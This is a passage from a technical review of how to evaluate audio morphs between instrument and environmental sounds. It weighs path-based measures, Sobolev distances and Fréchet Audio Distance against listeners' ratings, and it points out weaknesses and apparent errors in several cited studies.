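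In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) used a newer method that measures how sensitive people are to changes in a network's features. They altered an image step by step in directions defined by the network and used each person's answers to find the point at which the change became visible. People were less sensitive to changes in Gram matrices from an early layer than in those from later layers. Gram matrices are also one form of style embedding, so a similar experiment with instrument notes could show which changes in a style embedding listeners hear.

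### Measuring a path

Researchers who work on image generators use a measure called perceptual path length, which Tero Karras and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is the average of

d(D(z(t)), D(z(t + ε))) / ε²

over many random paths and positions t. D is the decoder, ε is a tiny step, and d is a perceptual distance that grows with the square of a small change. The result is the average squared rate of perceived change.

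If the endpoints are fixed and 1 unit apart, the lowest possible value is 1, for a direct path with even steps. The S-shaped path described earlier, on which nearly all the change happens around the midpoint, has a value of about 3.3. But the usual version averages over random endpoints, so a decoder can also get a low value by making all its outputs similar, and would get zero if it always produced the same note.

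Niu and colleagues proposed several measures for audio. To test whether the middle sound favours one endpoint, they calculate

|d₀ / (d₀ + d₁) − 0.5|

where d₀ and d₁ are its distances from the two endpoints in MFCCs. For the whole path, they add up the CDPAM distances between neighbouring sounds. They treat a small total as a sign that the sounds are intermediate, and use the mean and standard deviation of the steps to measure smoothness. CDPAM matched listeners poorly on the timbre benchmark, so it is a questionable choice for instruments.

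Another weakness of the total is that it falls when the endpoints become more alike. When Niu and colleagues gave their system a more informative text description of each recording, it reproduced the endpoints better, with an error of 0.155 instead of 0.178. But the total rose from 0.847 to 1.077, which counts as worse. They suggest that the better copies differed more from each other, leaving a larger difference to span.

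Their midpoint test also favours their own system. The test uses MFCCs, which summarize much the same information as the spectrograms the system uses to search for evenly spaced sounds, so a small midpoint error is almost guaranteed. The search reduced that error from 0.099 to 0.047 for pairs of musical recordings. It also reduced the standard deviation of the CDPAM steps from 0.065 to 0.045, which is better evidence because the search didn't use CDPAM.

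In *MorphFader*, a system for morphing between two text prompts, Kamath, Gupta and Nanayakkara (2024) measured smoothness with CLAP instead. They calculated the similarity between each sound and a text prompt, then correlated it with the sound's position on the path. A perfectly steady change gives a correlation of 1. A plain crossfade can do well on this test because the first sound fades steadily as the second gets louder. *Smorph* reports a similar problem with its own smoothness score. On single notes, a crossfade scored 0.324, while two versions of the new system scored 0.307 and 0.523.

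### Distance from an ideal path

Chasle Cauchy and colleagues combined directness and evenness in a single measure. They treat the embeddings along a path as a function f(t), where t runs from 0 to 1. The ideal path g(t) goes in a straight line from one endpoint to the other at constant speed. The simpler version of their measure is

S₀ = √( ∫ ‖f(t) − g(t)‖² dt )

which shows how far the path strays from the ideal position. The other version also compares velocities:

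S₁ = S₀ + √( ∫ ‖f′(t) − g′(t)‖² dt )

Mathematicians call these Sobolev distances. The extra term matters when a path stays near the line but keeps changing direction. Suppose the endpoints are at 0 and 1. The path t² starts slowly and speeds up, while t + 0.05 sin(10πt) stays close to the line but repeatedly doubles back. S₀ is larger for the first path (0.18 versus 0.04), but S₁ is larger for the second (1.15 versus 0.76).

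#### Metal, wood and misleading paths

To test the measure, the researchers needed paths that they could assume were good. They used a synthesizer that simulates a struck rectangular surface and changed only its damping, which controls how quickly high frequencies die away. Light damping sounds like metal, and heavy damping sounds like wood. They made 1,000 paths of each of these kinds:

- **Ideal:** damping changes in equal steps on a logarithmic scale.
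- **Uneven:** the sounds crowd around the endpoints, leaving one huge step.
- **Scattered:** each sound is the right distance from the starting sound but in an arbitrary direction.
- **Random:** the sounds in between have nothing to do with the endpoints.

They chose the sounds for the scattered paths from 50,000 synthesized examples. These are the average results, using embeddings from the music model MERT:

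| Measure | Ideal | Uneven | Scattered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of position with distance from the start (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| Total of the steps (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 1.15 | 5.59 |
| Midpoint error (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| S₀ (lower is better) | 69 | 114 | 172 | 841 |
| S₁ (lower is better) | 350 | 690 | 2,590 | see below |

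The printed value of S₁ for random paths works out to 13, which must be a misprint because S₁ can't be smaller than S₀. The intended value is probably about 13,000.

Each older measure scored a bad path at least as well as the ideal one. The first row is a version of the MorphFader measure that uses distance from the starting sound. It can't detect the scattered paths because a sound can be the right distance from a metal plate without being any closer to wood. The total step length can't detect uneven spacing because steps along a straight line always add up to the distance between its ends. Random sounds score well on the midpoint error because they tend to be about equally far from both endpoints.

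However, the comparison seems to leave out the standard deviation of the step sizes, the part of Niu's smoothness measure that would have revealed the uneven paths. The paper gives a smoothness value of 0.02 for both ideal and uneven paths, which appears to be just the mean step. If there are 11 sounds between the endpoints, one step of an uneven path, as the paper defines it, covers 90% of the distance and the other 11 steps cover less than 1% each. The standard deviation is then about three times the mean, compared with zero for even steps. Reporting it alongside the total would have shown both the uneven and the scattered paths.

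The Sobolev measures also succeed partly because the researchers made the bad paths by departing from a straight, even line, and S₀ and S₁ measure such departures. The test confirms that the measures work as designed, but it doesn't show that they match what people hear.

#### Which embeddings follow the ideal path

The researchers also used the ideal paths to compare embeddings. They divided each embedding's score by its average score for random paths to account for differences in embedding size.

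| Embedding | S₀ relative to random | S₁ relative to random |
|---|---|---|
| MERT-v1-330M | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| MERT-v0-public | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| MERT-v1-95M | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Microsoft's CLAP | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| MFCCs | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| LAION-CLAP, general audio | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| VGGish | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| LAION-CLAP, music | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Chasle Cauchy and colleagues conclude that newer and larger models tend to do better. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the smaller MERT models, with about 95 million parameters, beat CLAP models with nearly 160 million.

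The ranking differs somewhat from the one based on timbre ratings. LAION-CLAP matched listeners' judgments of instrument notes slightly better than MFCCs did, but it does worse than they do on the path test. Only some of the models appear in both comparisons, and the versions may differ. For example, the path test omits the CLAP style embedding that did best on the benchmark. It also varies only one quality of one kind of sound, so it would be risky to conclude that matching ratings and following paths are unrelated.

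#### Do even settings sound even?

The test assumes that equal steps in the logarithm of damping sound equally large. The researchers chose the range by listening informally and checked 32 sounds at its extremes, but they did not test the steps in between with listeners.

Their results give a reason to question the assumption. The midpoint error on the ideal paths was 0.19, so in MERT's space the middle sound was more than twice as far from one endpoint as from the other. Without a listening test, we can't tell whether the settings sound uneven or MERT's distances distort settings that sound even.

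If people hear a fairly sudden change from metal to wood, the test would penalize an embedding for matching what they hear. If perceived position followed the S-shaped curve from the earlier example, an embedding that matched listeners perfectly would have an S₀ of about 0.20 for endpoints 1 unit apart. An embedding that missed the sudden change and followed the damping setting would have an S₀ of zero, the best possible score.

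Chasle Cauchy and colleagues leave the comparison with human judgments to future work. Even if that comparison goes well, a measure that depends on embeddings will still have the weakness that metamers reveal. A noisy sound could have an embedding exactly on the ideal line, and it would then score perfectly on S₀ and S₁.

### Fréchet Audio Distance and human ratings

Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) compares generated recordings with real ones as two collections. A program embeds both collections and summarizes each by its average embedding μ and its covariances Σ, which describe how the embeddings spread out. Then

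FAD = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

where r marks the real recordings, 9 marks the generated ones, and tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. If each embedding were a single number, FAD would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Fréchet audio distance (FAD) can penalize good morphs when the reference collection contains only the endpoints. Suppose half the reference sounds are clarinets at 0 on one embedding dimension and half are trumpets at 10, so the mean and standard deviation are both 5. A system that produces perfect midpoints places every sound at 5, with no spread, and gets a FAD of 25. A system that ignores the request and returns equal numbers of clarinets and trumpets gets 0, the best possible score.

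For ordinary generated sounds, FAD's agreement with listeners depends heavily on the embedding. *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (Tailleur, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared FAD with 91 people's ratings of sounds such as barking, footsteps and rain. Averaging the ratings for each of nine systems in each of seven categories gave 63 scores for quality and 63 for fit to the category. With embeddings from one version of PANNs, the rank correlation between FAD and the ratings was above 0.5, counting low FAD as good. It was below 0.1 with VGGish, the embedding originally used for FAD, and a MERT model also did very poorly.

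VGGish may have been at a disadvantage. Eight of the nine systems were chosen for the study because they had the best FAD scores in a competition. If the organizers used VGGish to calculate those scores, the systems' VGGish scores would have been similar, which would tend to lower the correlation. Reducing all the embeddings to 128 numbers changed the correlations by only about 0.01, so embedding size doesn't explain the differences.

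A model's success at one task was also a poor guide to its success at another. PANNs matched timbre ratings poorly but gave the best FAD here. The 95-million-parameter MERT model followed the metal-to-wood paths well but gave a nearly useless FAD for environmental sounds. MERT was trained on music, so the type of sound may partly explain this difference.

Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, explains that the choice of embedding matters because FAD can't detect damage that leaves a recording's embedding unchanged. Jeong altered speech and environmental recordings in controlled ways and measured how much FAD changed, on a scale where 1 is an encoder's largest response to any alteration. Noise, muffling and reverberation produced an average response of 0.46 with AudioMAE, which learned by reconstructing missing parts of spectrograms,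 but only 0.15 with the speech recognizer Whisper. Reversing or shuffling the recordings produced a response of 0.50 with Whisper but only 0.04 with Encodec. FAD based on Encodec could therefore miss a morph whose attack comes at the wrong time.

Jeong did not run a listening test, so the experiment shows what each encoder responds to but not what listeners mind. *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (2025) compared FAD with listening scores, using embeddings from networks that compress audio. Encodec gave the weakest correlation, and DAC, a higher-fidelity network, correlated more strongly.

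### Automatic measures against listeners' opinions of morphs

Kamath and colleagues are among the few to report both path measures and listeners' opinions for the same systems. They compared MorphFader with plain mixing and with an audio generator given a written prompt for a morph. They applied the automatic measures to 1,100 sounds from each method. Eighteen people heard the midpoints for 20 pairs of sounds and rated how plausible each was as a morph.

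| Method | Smoothness | FAD from the endpoint sounds (lower is better) | Listeners' rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFader | 0.61 | 0.25 | 50.5 |
| Mixing | 0.61 | 0.92 | 29.5 |
| Written prompt | 0.34 | 1.53 | 45.3 |

Listeners rated mixing far below MorphFader, although the two were equally smooth. They also preferred the prompted sounds to the mixes, even though mixing scored better than prompting on all six automatic measures in the paper. Part of the disagreement may arise because the measures covered whole paths while listeners judged midpoints. A prompt that produces a convincing midpoint may still give an erratic series when the requested proportions change. But someone who used these measures to choose between mixing and prompting for a single hybrid would have picked mixing, which listeners liked less.

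*Mix2Morph* tested a different kind of hybrid, such as a sound with the behaviour of a barking dog and the timbre of a car horn. Its 25 listeners labelled each sound and rated how well it captured the prompt, from 1 to 5. Each person heard 80 sounds, made by four systems from 20 prompts. One of the systems, latent granular resynthesis, rebuilds a sound from small pieces of another. The table compares the listeners' answers with two automatic measures. One of these, "Both sounds present", combines the hybrid's similarity to the description of each of the two sounds, as measured by a text-matching model.

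| System | Labelled a morph | Average rating | Both sounds present (higher is better) | FAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix2Morph | 77% | 3.52 | 0.725 | 1.220 |
| Plain mixing | at most 36% | 3.13 | 0.758 | 1.293 |
| Latent granular resynthesis | 71% | 2.09 | 0.539 | 1.290 |
| MorphFader | 35% | 1.73 | 0.418 | 1.430 |

Listeners usually heard the output of latent granular resynthesis as a morph but rated it poorly, so a measure that only detected whether two sounds had fused would have overrated the method. Its FAD was almost the same as that of plain mixing (1.290 against 1.293), although listeners' ratings of the two differed by more than a point. The measure of whether both sounds were present ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the listeners' ratings, but it put plain mixing first, since a mix contains both sounds in full.

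Fusion still seems to help. Mixes that listeners labelled as morphs had an average rating of 3.79, compared with 3.13 for all mixes. *Mix2Morph* suggests that mixing can be enough for some pairs, such as impacts that start together.

MorphFader did much better than mixing in a test by its own researchers, but much worse than mixing in this later test. The tasks differed, and MorphFader is designed to blend two sounds evenly, so it cannot take the behaviour from one and the timbre from the other. It also produced lower-fidelity audio than the other systems in the later test. A score based only on the sound could not predict both results, because what listeners accept depends partly on what they are asked to judge.

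*Mix2Morph* also proposes measuring fusion by how much of the variation in a sound's DAC embedding two dimensions can capture, on the theory that one fused sound is simpler than two separate ones. A professional sound designer and one of the researchers labelled 250 clips, and the measure had a rank correlation of 0.9 with the label "morph" (p = 0.037). A correlation of 0.9 gives that p-value when there are only five data points, so the researchers probably compared five groups of clips instead of all 250 individually. They also chose this measure after trying several, which makes a high correlation more likely to arise by chance.

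### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares how well models agree with timbre ratings to how often listeners accept the sounds those models generate between instruments, so whether the first predicts the second is still an open question. The metamer experiment is about word recognition, the tests of FAD mostly concern complete generated sounds, and the listening tests of morphs don't include alignment scores.

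Researchers could test this directly by training a range of autoencoders on the same notes and scoring their embeddings against listeners' similarity ratings. Other listeners would then judge how natural the midpoints sound, where they fall between the endpoints, and whether each is heard as a single sound. The test would need more than a handful of models, because a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level with six models, compared with 0.44 with 20.

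Researchers should also train several decoders for each encoder. Decoders that share an encoder have the same alignment score, so the score can't explain differences in how listeners judge their hybrids. If those differences were as large as the differences between encoders, developers would learn more from listening to the hybrids than from improving the score.
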